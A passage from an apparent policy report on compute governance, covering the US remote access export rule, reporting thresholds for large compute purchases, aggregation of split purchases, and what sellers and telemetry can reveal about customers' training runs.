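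In the same document, BIS explained its new reading of section 744.23, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" that is based in a restricted country or has an ultimate parent there. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the requirement in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. BIS now says that "for an entity" has always covered shipments made on such a company's behalf. Holland & Knight quotes two examples. In one, the restricted company buys the chips directly or indirectly. In the other, it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the total compute.

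The older control therefore depends on the restricted company's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power. The table compares the two rules for a single foreign data centre with one restricted customer, assuming that the supplier knows about the customer and the recommender exception does not apply.

| Total capacity | Restricted company's use | Licence under section 744.24? | Licence under BIS's reading of section 744.23? |
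|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million TPP | 8 million (80%) | No | Yes |
| 100 million TPP | 10 million (10%) | No | No |
| 100 million TPP | 20 million (20%) | Yes | No |
| 100 million TPP | 60 million (60%) | Yes | Yes |

A share is a poor measure of what a customer can train, because 8 million TPP is the same computing power in a small data centre as in a large one. It may be better evidence of who the chips were for when the supplier shipped them. Nvidia appears to have followed the majority test in November 2026, when it told data centres that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre that met that limit could still need a licence under the new section, as in the table's third row.

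Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "significant but contestable". The objection has some force, partly because of BIS's earlier advice. The words "for an entity" also contain no percentage, so a company reading them in 2023 could hardly have worked out that 49% was lawful and 51% was not. The National Law Review, which calls the new reading retroactive, adds that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would limit cloud services to China.

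A reasonable counterargument is that the 2009 opinion was about whether a computing service is itself an export, while section 744.23 is about shipping chips, which plainly is one. A supplier that sent a whole cluster to Malaysia knowing that a single Chinese developer would use all of it might fairly have been said to ship the chips "for" that developer. This argument is good for exclusive use and for purchases through a front company, but much weaker for a data centre with many customers where one happens to pass 50%.

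BIS advises companies that broke the control under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. But a company with an old contract could concede a legal point by disclosing that it might otherwise win. Katten recommends that companies speak to a lawyer first.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

The older control's complicated history also makes it harder to say what the law required in a given month. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. It also moved the licence requirement for the more powerful chips from section 744.23 to another section, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*.

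BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. This was two days before the rule was due to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, and exporters did not know whether BIS had also suspended the 2023 control that the Diffusion Rule had partly moved. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS told exporters in May 2026 that the earlier requirements still applied, including licences for exports to companies based in China. It was not obvious from that reminder that the requirements covered a cloud company in Malaysia renting out its chips.

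The remote access rule finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, removing the country tiers, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. One exception would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. WilmerHale calls the new 12 million threshold notably low by comparison and expects more companies to exceed it. The comparison is loose because the old figure capped licence-free chip shipments to a customer in a year, while the new one counts only access by restricted companies. A European provider with no such customers can now buy far more than 26.9 million TPP without a licence.

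### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to go further and regulate a service, even when a non-American company provides it outside the United States. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the 2018 act to cover remote access to technology through the cloud. The bill had some support from both parties but has not become law. If BIS needed the bill to control remote access, it probably lacks the authority to do so now.

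BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacks the power already, since agencies sometimes ask for explicit powers to avoid a court case over powers they believe they have. BIS's legal position is also stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. Section 744.24 formally regulates the shipment of chips when the shipper knows how a data centre will use them, and export law commonly controls goods by their expected use. The provision on later changes of use is more open to legal challenge. When the Finnish company gives a Chinese customer a login in 2029, no goods move and the same company keeps the chips. Treating the login as a transfer makes the rule effective against rentals, but it is also the part of the rule that comes closest to regulating the service itself.

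A court could therefore uphold the duties on chip suppliers but strike down the duties on data centres that change customers. There is no sign yet of a challenge. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a client alert from 3 December, mentions neither a lawsuit nor further guidance from BIS. This is weak evidence, because a client alert may not cover every court filing or agency notice.

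Congress could require compute providers to report large purchases without deciding whether a rental is an export. The dispute is mainly a reason not to interpret the 2018 act as imposing a general reporting duty, especially for a sale between two American companies in the United States.

### Deadlines and unsettled wording

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies before publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, and a data centre that applies in December needs a decision in about two months. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline, and companies cannot count on BIS to clarify the rule in between. Shipments already on their way on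 the publication date had a separate 30-day grace period.

A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. A data centre that kept the same customers after 19 November may have made no new transfer, so section 744.24 might not otherwise apply to its existing chips. BIS may simply be threatening to cut off the data centre's future supplies.

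The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold. That is the natural reading, because BIS elsewhere uses "significant" for access above that level. If BIS means a lower threshold, some smaller data centres have a deadline they do not know about.

It is also unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing power rented by separate restricted customers. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 3 million TPP from the same data centre. Each is below the 12 million threshold, but the total is 15 million. In its preamble, BIS describes the threshold in terms of access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Katten advises data centres to track compute for each customer group, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that they will need to measure it across all their customers. Five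 unrelated companies are unlikely to train one model together, so counting each group separately would better fit the concern about large training runs. Until BIS decides, a careful provider would count all 15 million.

### What the rule would reveal about a private contract

Suppliers must be able to produce the customer information they collect, but BIS does not receive it automatically. A supplier that concludes that no licence is necessary can ship the chips and keep its records. BIS would learn about a compute contract mainly from a licence application, a recommender-system filing or an investigation.

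A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS left out of its own summary. Shipments to the five countries do not need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then report each month. According to the National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the TPP.

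If an American cloud company installs 20,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS will learn how many arrived and when. It may not learn who rents them, since the cloud company can sign up customers after delivery. An American developer could reserve the whole cluster without the supplier having to file a new report. The cloud company would still need a licence under section 744.24 to give a restricted company access above the threshold.

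The rule also does not measure training runs. A restricted customer with access to 13 million TPP for one day would exceed the threshold, while one with 11 million TPP for a year would not, despite having about 300 times as much total compute. The threshold applies equally to training and inference, so BIS could approve a licence and know exactly how much capacity the customer had without knowing whether the customer was training a model.

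Most of the largest private compute contracts are outside the rule because their customers are American or European companies. According to the National Law Review, data centres in the United States are also outside it. Chips installed there have not left the country, the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, and the note on customer checks refers to a "foreign data center". A Chinese developer renting 15 million TPP in Virginia would therefore not trigger section 744.24, although other restrictions might apply. The January 2024 cloud proposal, which never came into force, was aimed at such rentals.

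## Choosing the unit and level of a reporting threshold

The remote access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP limits the size of a group of chips at one moment, while California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a total that even a small cluster can reach if it runs long enough. A rule on large compute purchases could use either unit, or count chip-hours or money.

| Unit | Who can measure it | When it is known | What happens as chips improve |
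|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a training run | Developer; the seller can calculate only a maximum | Estimated before the run, measured during and after it | The count stays the same but costs less to reach |
| Capacity at one time (TPP or operations per second) | Buyer and seller, from the maker's ratings | At signing if the contract names the chips, otherwise at delivery | Fewer chips reach the threshold |
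| Chip-hours contracted | Buyer and seller, from the contract and billing records | At signing for reserved capacity, afterwards for spot capacity | Each hour provides more computation unless the rule adjusts for chip type |
| Money | Buyer and seller | At signing if the price is fixed | The threshold moves with rental prices, up or down |

FLOP is the unit closest to what governments want to know, and it suits a reporting duty on the developer but not one on the seller.

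Capacity is easier to check because the inputs are a chip count and a published rating. But a capacity threshold also goes out of date, because newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. By the National Law Review's figures, 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. Five of Nvidia's racks, each with 72 B200s, exceed it. The B300's higher rating also seems to come mostly from its speed in a 4-bit number format, which is more useful for inference than for training, so TPP probably exaggerates the chip's advantage in training.

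A fixed capacity threshold can also go from covering one or two companies to dozens. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2023 executive order's cluster threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals about 101,000 H100s. That was roughly OpenAI's total across all its sites when President Biden signed the order, but about 6% of its total two years later.

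### Why money is a poor unit

A dollar threshold needs no technical knowledge, and every company tracks what it pays, but compute prices vary a great deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A buyer with $100 million could get 36 million hours at $2.74 and 22 million at $4.50.

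Prices can also rise or fall over time. An index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) shows the price of a B300 rising from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. It fell to $7.19 in November, after the United States restricted remote access by Chinese companies. A $100 million threshold would have covered purchases above about 22 million B300-hours in late 2025, but above about 13 million at the end of October 2026.

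The largest buyers may also pay less. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relays a report that SpaceX cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, closer to what Anthropic and Google had been paying in bulk. A dollar threshold therefore lets the companies of most interest to an authority buy more compute before they have to report.

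Even among large buyers, spending is a poor measure of computing capacity. Planet Earth & Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble*, a newsletter sceptical of the industry, says Elon Musk's AI company is contracted to supply 222,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month. If the figures are right, Anthropic pays about $7.70 per chip-hour and Google about $11.50. The chips may be of different types, but someone who saw only the invoices would conclude that Google had three quarters as much capacity as Anthropic, when it had half as many chips.

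A rule could use a standard market price instead, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, but few reliable ones exist. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the CFTC has asked whether compute futures should settle to a price that the commission cannot independently observe or verify.

Chip-hours avoid most of these problems. The seller already records them for billing, and the buyer knows the number when it reserves capacity. A rule would need to adjust for chip type, which it could do by converting chip-hours to H100 equivalents using each chip's TPP rating. An hour on a B200 would count as about 2.3 H100-hours. The monthly futures that CME Group planned use a similar unit.

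### The existing thresholds on one scale

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. That would cost about $192 million at the October transaction price of $2.74 per hour, $248 million at the median advertised price and $316 million at Nebius's on-demand price.

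The table converts each threshold into the number of H100s needed to reach it in 90 days. For the two capacity thresholds, the number of chips is fixed, and the other columns show what those chips could do in 90 days.

| Threshold | H100s for 90 days | Chip-hours | Training FLOP at 40% utilisation | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule, 12 million TPP | 758 | 1.6 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.5 million |
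| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 7 million | 10²⁵ | $19 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, $100 million | 16,900 | 36 million | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | $100 million |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 | 70 million | 10²⁶ | $192 million |
| BIS's 2024 cluster proposal, 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 218 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | $598 million |

The highest threshold is more than 100 times the lowest. A cluster at the remote access threshold would need about 386 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster at the 2024 cluster threshold would finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. The remote access threshold would be far too low as a general reporting trigger, since a company can exceed it by spending about $50,000 a day.

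These conversions depend heavily on utilisation and number format. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 15%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 187 million chip-hours. A developer that trained in an 8-bit format could double the peak speed and need only 35 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. An authority therefore could not assume that a company with 50 million chip-hours was unable to complete such a run.

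### How much purchased compute goes into a final model

Most of the compute a developer buys does not go into the final training run of a released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of it. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. According to another Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on inference that year, so final runs accounted for about 7% of the combined spending.

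Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs used 12.3% of research and development compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ in size, country and business, so OpenAI's low share is less likely to have been an accident.

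By 2025, inference had grown to about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI. If final runs still used a tenth of the other half, they accounted for about 5% of the company's total compute. The next table applies that share to three purchases. It treats a share of spending as a share of chip-hours, which is reasonable if a company pays about the same for every hour.

| H100 chip-hours bought in a year | If 5% goes to final runs | If everything goes to one run |
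|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 350 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.4 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Suppose the reporting threshold were a purchase of 70 million chip-hours, the amount needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that divided its compute as OpenAI did would cross it with final runs totalling half the EU's threshold. The company would have to grow 20 times larger for its final runs to total 10²⁶ FLOP. Even then, no single run would usually reach that size, because the total would be split among several models released that year. If the aim were only to find runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, most reports would be false alarms. Companies that buy chips purely to answer customers' questions would trigger more false alarms.

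Raising the threshold to 1.4 billion chip-hours would remove most of these reports. But a developer that used all its compute for training could then complete 19 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without reaching the threshold. A new lab with no customers, or one trying to train a model in secret, is likely to use a much larger share of its compute for training than OpenAI does.

Some of the apparent false alarms would also be useful. Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models, so a large model that a company keeps in-house falls into the other 90%. The run-based laws are weakest on these models. A purchase report would show the authority which companies had enough compute to train such a model, though not whether they had trained one.

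### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts at a task. This is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that its utilisation is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so even specialists are unsure of the figure. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 281 million H100 chip-hours and cost about $770 million.

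A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning can therefore spend much more before it reaches a run-based threshold. If it paid roughly $550 million for 200 million chip-hours and ran the chips at 10% utilisation, it would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the California and New York threshold. A threshold in chip-hours would easily cover this purchase. The attempts can also run on separate groups of machines connected by slower links than pre-training requires, so a threshold that depends on fast networking within one cluster could miss much of the work.

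The size of a run has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected growth to resume, perhaps only for a while. Meanwhile, companies kept building data centres, so their available compute grew relative to the size of their runs. Purchases and run sizes can diverge for years, so a rule that tracks only one would give a misleading picture.

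Distillation is a harder problem, whichever unit the threshold uses. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of that model's abilities without repeating the work behind them. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the data would total 26 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on it once would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/600 of the EU threshold.

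The model's earlier pre-training would also count, and might be large enough to meet the threshold on its own. But distillation can save a developer much of the experimentation that leading companies pay for, so its total purchases may be small as well. Lowering the threshold to cover distillation would also cover thousands of ordinary companies. The European Commission can already designate particular models because of their capabilities, and a power like this deals with the problem better than any numerical threshold.

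### Adding related purchases together

A developer can divide a large purchase among several sellers, subsidiaries or years. US rules on cash transactions have dealt with the same problem for decades. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. It must count all its branches together. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch and $6,000 at another on the same business day, it must report a deposit of $12,000.

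If the customer uses two banks, neither has to add the other's deposit. The ban on structuring, in 31 USC 5324, covers deposits split this way, but the government has to prove that the customer meant to evade the reports. Intent would be difficult to prove with compute, since a developer may use four sellers because none of them has enough chips alone.

A compute rule should therefore require the buyer to add up its purchases whatever its reasons for dividing them. Suppose the threshold is 70 million H100 chip-hours and a developer needs 84 million, enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It buys them as follows:

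| Seller | Company that signs | Period of use | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | October to December 2027 | 24 million |
| B | Developer | January to March 2028 | 22 million |
| C | Developer's subsidiary | October to December 2027 | 20 million |
| D | Developer's subsidiary | January to March 2028 | 18 million |

No seller supplies more than 24 million, so none reaches the threshold. Adding each signing company's purchases from all sellers gives 46 million for the developer and 38 million for the subsidiary. Combining the two companies but counting by calendar year gives 44 million for 2027 and 40 million for 2028. Only a rule that counts the whole corporate group's purchases from all sellers over any 12-month period gives 84 million.

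The cash rules are a good model for combining sales by one seller, including sales through different branches or brokers when the seller knows who the real buyer is. They do not automatically treat separate companies with the same owner as one person, so a compute rule would need a test of common control, as SB 53 has for revenue. It would also need a much longer period than the cash rules' single business day, because a training run lasts for months.

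The 12-month period should be a rolling one, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting by splitting a run across two years, as in the example. The threshold should also count only the chip-hours the buyer can use within that period. A company that reserves 3,000 H100s for five years signs for 131 million chip-hours but can use only 26 million in any 12 months. Counting the whole contract would put the company above the threshold, even though it would need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

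Sellers do not know what a buyer has purchased elsewhere, so the buyer has to add up its own purchases. Sellers could provide a check by reporting each customer that reaches a much lower threshold, such as 7 million chip-hours in 12 months. All four sellers in the example would then have to report, and the authority could add their figures together if it knew that the two buyers were related. The developer would need more than a dozen sellers to stay under the lower threshold with each one. Splitting pre-training across that many unconnected sites would be slow and difficult, though splitting experiments or reinforcement learning would be easier.

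### The tiers in the withdrawn US draft

With a single threshold, a legislator must choose between too many reports and too few. BIS considered a tiered system for chip exports in early 2026. Bloomberg reported on the draft on 5 March, and by 13 March the government had withdrawn it without publishing it. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reconstructs the tiers from press reports, so the details are second-hand.

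Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, would have had a limited exemption. Above 1,000, the buyer would probably have needed the US government's approval before the seller could apply for an export licence, and would have had to disclose details such as the data centre's purpose and who was leasing its capacity. If one company wanted more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient would have had to invest in the American AI industry.

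If each GB300 chip is assigned the B300's TPP rating, the lower boundary equals about 54 million TPP, or 3,400 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 86 days. The upper boundary equals roughly 680,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four days at the same utilisation. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power xAI was using at the end of 2025 is lower, at the equivalent of 615,000 H100s.

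The middle tier was therefore so wide that it would have put a buyer that needed two years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same class as one that needed five days. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted by Fudan University, thought the rule could help limit the spread of the technology but called its licence requirements "overly broad". He worried that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. That objection is much weaker against a reporting rule, which requires no permission. A reporting rule could usefully keep the draft's idea of asking more of larger buyers, with the boundaries between tiers closer together.

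### A two-level threshold

The figures above suggest two reporting thresholds, both measured in H100-equivalent chip-hours that a corporate group can use in any 12 months. At 70 million, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the buyer used everything for training, the buyer would send a short notice. At 1.4 billion, the buyer would file a fuller report, because a company that divided its compute as OpenAI did would be putting about 10²⁶ FLOP into final runs.

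The lower level corresponds to about 8,000 H100s running all year at a cost of $192 million, and the upper level to 160,000 at $3.8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put each of them at more than seven times the upper level. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue, or the developer with four sellers, would cross at least the lower level before it could train a very large model. Some companies that only run inference would also cross it and have to send an unnecessary notice, which is a small burden for contracts of this size.

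The levels would need regular review. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. A company growing that fast would go from the lower level to the upper in about 26 months, and the upper level would soon no longer separate the largest developers from the rest.

Some large runs would still fall outside the rule. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in an 8-bit format could stay below the lower level. Halving that level would cover it but would also bring more notices from ordinary businesses. Runs between the EU's threshold and 10²⁶ FLOP could also stay below the lower level, so the European Commission would still depend on developers to report them. Distilled models could stay far below both levels. Very large models that Google or Meta train in their own data centres could do the same, unless the rule counted internal supply.

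## What buyers and sellers would have to disclose

Investors already learn a few facts about private compute contracts, and sellers' billing systems hold many more. A report to a public authority would mostly draw on existing records, so lawmakers mainly have to choose which facts to require, from whom and when.

### What securities filings show

A company with shares listed in the United States must announce a material agreement within four business days if the agreement is outside its ordinary business. Selling compute is CoreWeave's ordinary business, so it generally has to file a customer contract only if its business substantially depends on that contract. It can black out terms in the filed contract that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential.

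CoreWeave's disclosure of its March 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives the customer's name, a maximum price of about $11.9 billion and an end date of October 2030. Those details do not show how many chips OpenAI would get, where the chips would be, what OpenAI would run on them or whether it would pass some of the capacity to another company.

At October 2026 H100 prices, $11.9 billion would buy between 2.6 billion and 4.3 billion chip-hours, or roughly 470 million to 780 million a year. The annual figure falls between the two reporting levels suggested above, 70 million and 1.4 billion. The estimate is crude because the parties agreed on their price earlier, and probably for different chips. An authority could tell from the filing that the contract was large, but not whether the chips formed one cluster that could train a very large model.

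Listed companies also publish their remaining performance obligations, which is the revenue they have under contract but have not yet earned, and roughly when they expect to earn it. CoreWeave's figure at the end of 2025 was $60.7 billion, a single total for all its customers. A jump in that total suggests that someone has made a large purchase but doesn't identify the buyer.

Privately held companies normally file nothing publicly. OpenAI had no listed shares when it signed the March 2025 agreement, so outsiders learned the terms from the seller. If the seller had also been private, they might have learned nothing. A special-purpose company that sells its debt only to large institutions usually makes no public filings either. Very large listed companies can also leave out a lot, since a $1 billion compute contract may not be material to a company the size of Microsoft or Google.

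### What a seller can learn without reading the customer's data

Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they already record.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
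| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
| Code, training data, settings of the training run | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

The provider can first use billing data to see which customers have clusters large enough to pre-train a frontier model, and then check the network. Pre-training needs fast links between all the machines because they constantly exchange results, whereas inference can run on many small groups of machines that each hold a copy of the model.

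Patterns of use over time can also help a provider tell training from inference. During pre-training, tens of thousands of chips tend to work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Inference for the public involves a continuous flow of requests and answers that usually rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask the customer what it intends to run, compare the answer with these signals, and investigate if the two disagree or the signals are unclear.

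They also recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. If a developer split a run between providers, each provider could still see that the developer had a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold.

It is uncertain how well identifying AI jobs would work in practice. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment that identified them with 95% accuracy, but in such studies researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

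Newer tests do somewhat better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a provider that checked every half minute would get three or four false alarms an hour on each inference chip. It would therefore need to look for a pattern over days, which is practical for a training run that lasts months.

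The classifier did worse against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and they left the type of disguise being tested out of its training. It caught between 43% and 87% of these disguised jobs. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that used several chips together, which is more encouraging because large training runs always use many chips. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a frontier run needs thousands of such machines.

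*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the more basic problem that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference, so a provider could correctly classify most of the work on a cluster as inference while the developer was training a model there. Counting chips and hours avoids this problem, so a reporting rule should rely on the count and use classification mainly to decide which customers to question.

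### Dedicated clusters and hosted chips

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, which controls only its own programs, from an operator, which controls the machines and all their software. A customer with a dedicated cluster can fall between the two because it often manages the software itself. The more of the software the customer controls, the less the seller can trust readings that pass through that software. The seller still has its billing records and usually its own measurements of power and network traffic.

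A host that only provides space, power and cooling knows much less. It can measure how much electricity the customer's machines draw and estimate how many chips are running, but the customer controls everything inside the machines. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work against an operator only if the chips themselves protected the readings from tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They used seventeen open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, all much smaller than frontier models. Someone has to get inside the server to attach the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an authority would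 probably need to monitor it on site. A host would need permission or a legal duty to do this to a customer's machines.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) studies another approach, measuring how quickly a chip completes set tasks and accesses its memory. Delays can indicate that the chip is busy with something else, even if nobody trusts the chip or the machine around it. This could help an inspector test a claim that chips are idle, but it is far from a routine reporting method.

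For hosted chips, the host can report the site, the power capacity, the dates and its customer's name. The buyer has to report the chips and their use.

### Checking who the customer is

Technical data is of little use if the authority does not know whose work it describes. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks to buyers of very large amounts of compute, as banks do to their clients. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a Harvard law journal article, describes the banking model they drew on. Under this model, a business verifies a customer's identity before providing the service, assesses the risk, examines risky customers more closely, monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government.

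The continued checks matter for compute because contracts last for years, and in that time a buyer can change owners or start working for somebody else. Egan and Heim recognised that customers could hide behind shell companies, use stolen identities or split their purchases. Heim and colleagues later suggested adopting banks' most thorough checks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Because of the remote access rule, some chip suppliers already ask similar questions about foreign data centres.

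### How the EU handles private energy contracts

European energy companies also buy and sell much of their energy through private contracts. The EU's regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency (REMIT) requires them to report these contracts to the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER), which looks for insider trading and market manipulation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256*, in force since 29 April 2026, sets out the current details.

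The regulation calls a contract standard if it concerns a product that trades on an organised marketplace, and non-standard if it does not. The reporting form and deadline depend on which type of contract it is.

| Electricity or gas supply | What the companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | Standard form | Two working days |
| Non-standard contract | A separate form | Ten working days after the parties sign, change or end it |
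| Purchase under a non-standard contract, once volume and price are fixed | Standard form | Ten working days |
| Private contract to supply a site able to use at least 600 gigawatt-hours a year | Details of the contract | Every six months |

Private contracts used to have a one-month reporting deadline, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Many of the new duties start in stages between October 2027 and July 2028, but ACER (2026) lists the revised deadlines among the first changes.

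Both parties to a private trade must report it. One can file for both, but the report must then identify each of them and include everything two separate reports would. ACER can ask for the original contract to check the report or to get information the form does not cover.

The earlier 2014 regulation's form for non-standard contracts shows what such a form needs. It had fields for the two parties, the beneficiary, the price or price formula, the total quantity, any right to vary that quantity, the delivery point, and the start and end dates. The 2026 regulation sets out a shorter list for hydrogen, a young market where companies report annually. They must give the parties' registration codes, the time of the transaction, the delivery profile, the type of hydrogen, the price and quantity, the delivery point, and information on the contract.

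REMIT, the EU's energy market regulation, suits compute in two ways. First, it requires a report on a general agreement and another on each fixed purchase made under it. Large compute customers often sign such agreements and order capacity later, as OpenAI and Nvidia did with CoreWeave. Second, it leaves less urgent transactions out of routine reporting. For example, companies have to report private trades within their corporate group only if ACER asks for them and gives reasons. That exemption would be a mistake for compute if the group included a developer that trained on its parent's chips.

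ACER needs prices because it looks for market manipulation. An authority that wants to know who can train a large model doesn't need them, as long as its threshold is in chip-hours. Compute reports could therefore omit the price, which is the term the parties most want to keep secret.

A site drawing about 68 megawatts all year would fall into the 600 gigawatt-hour category, and the largest AI data centres draw several times more. ACER should therefore receive reports on private electricity contracts for such sites in the EU, though the reports will not identify the companies that use the chips.

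### A possible compute report

The form below combines the energy fields with the functional test for a compute sale. The entries describe an invented contract. Larkfield AI is a developer, Larkfield Compute is its subsidiary and Tern Cloud is a provider.

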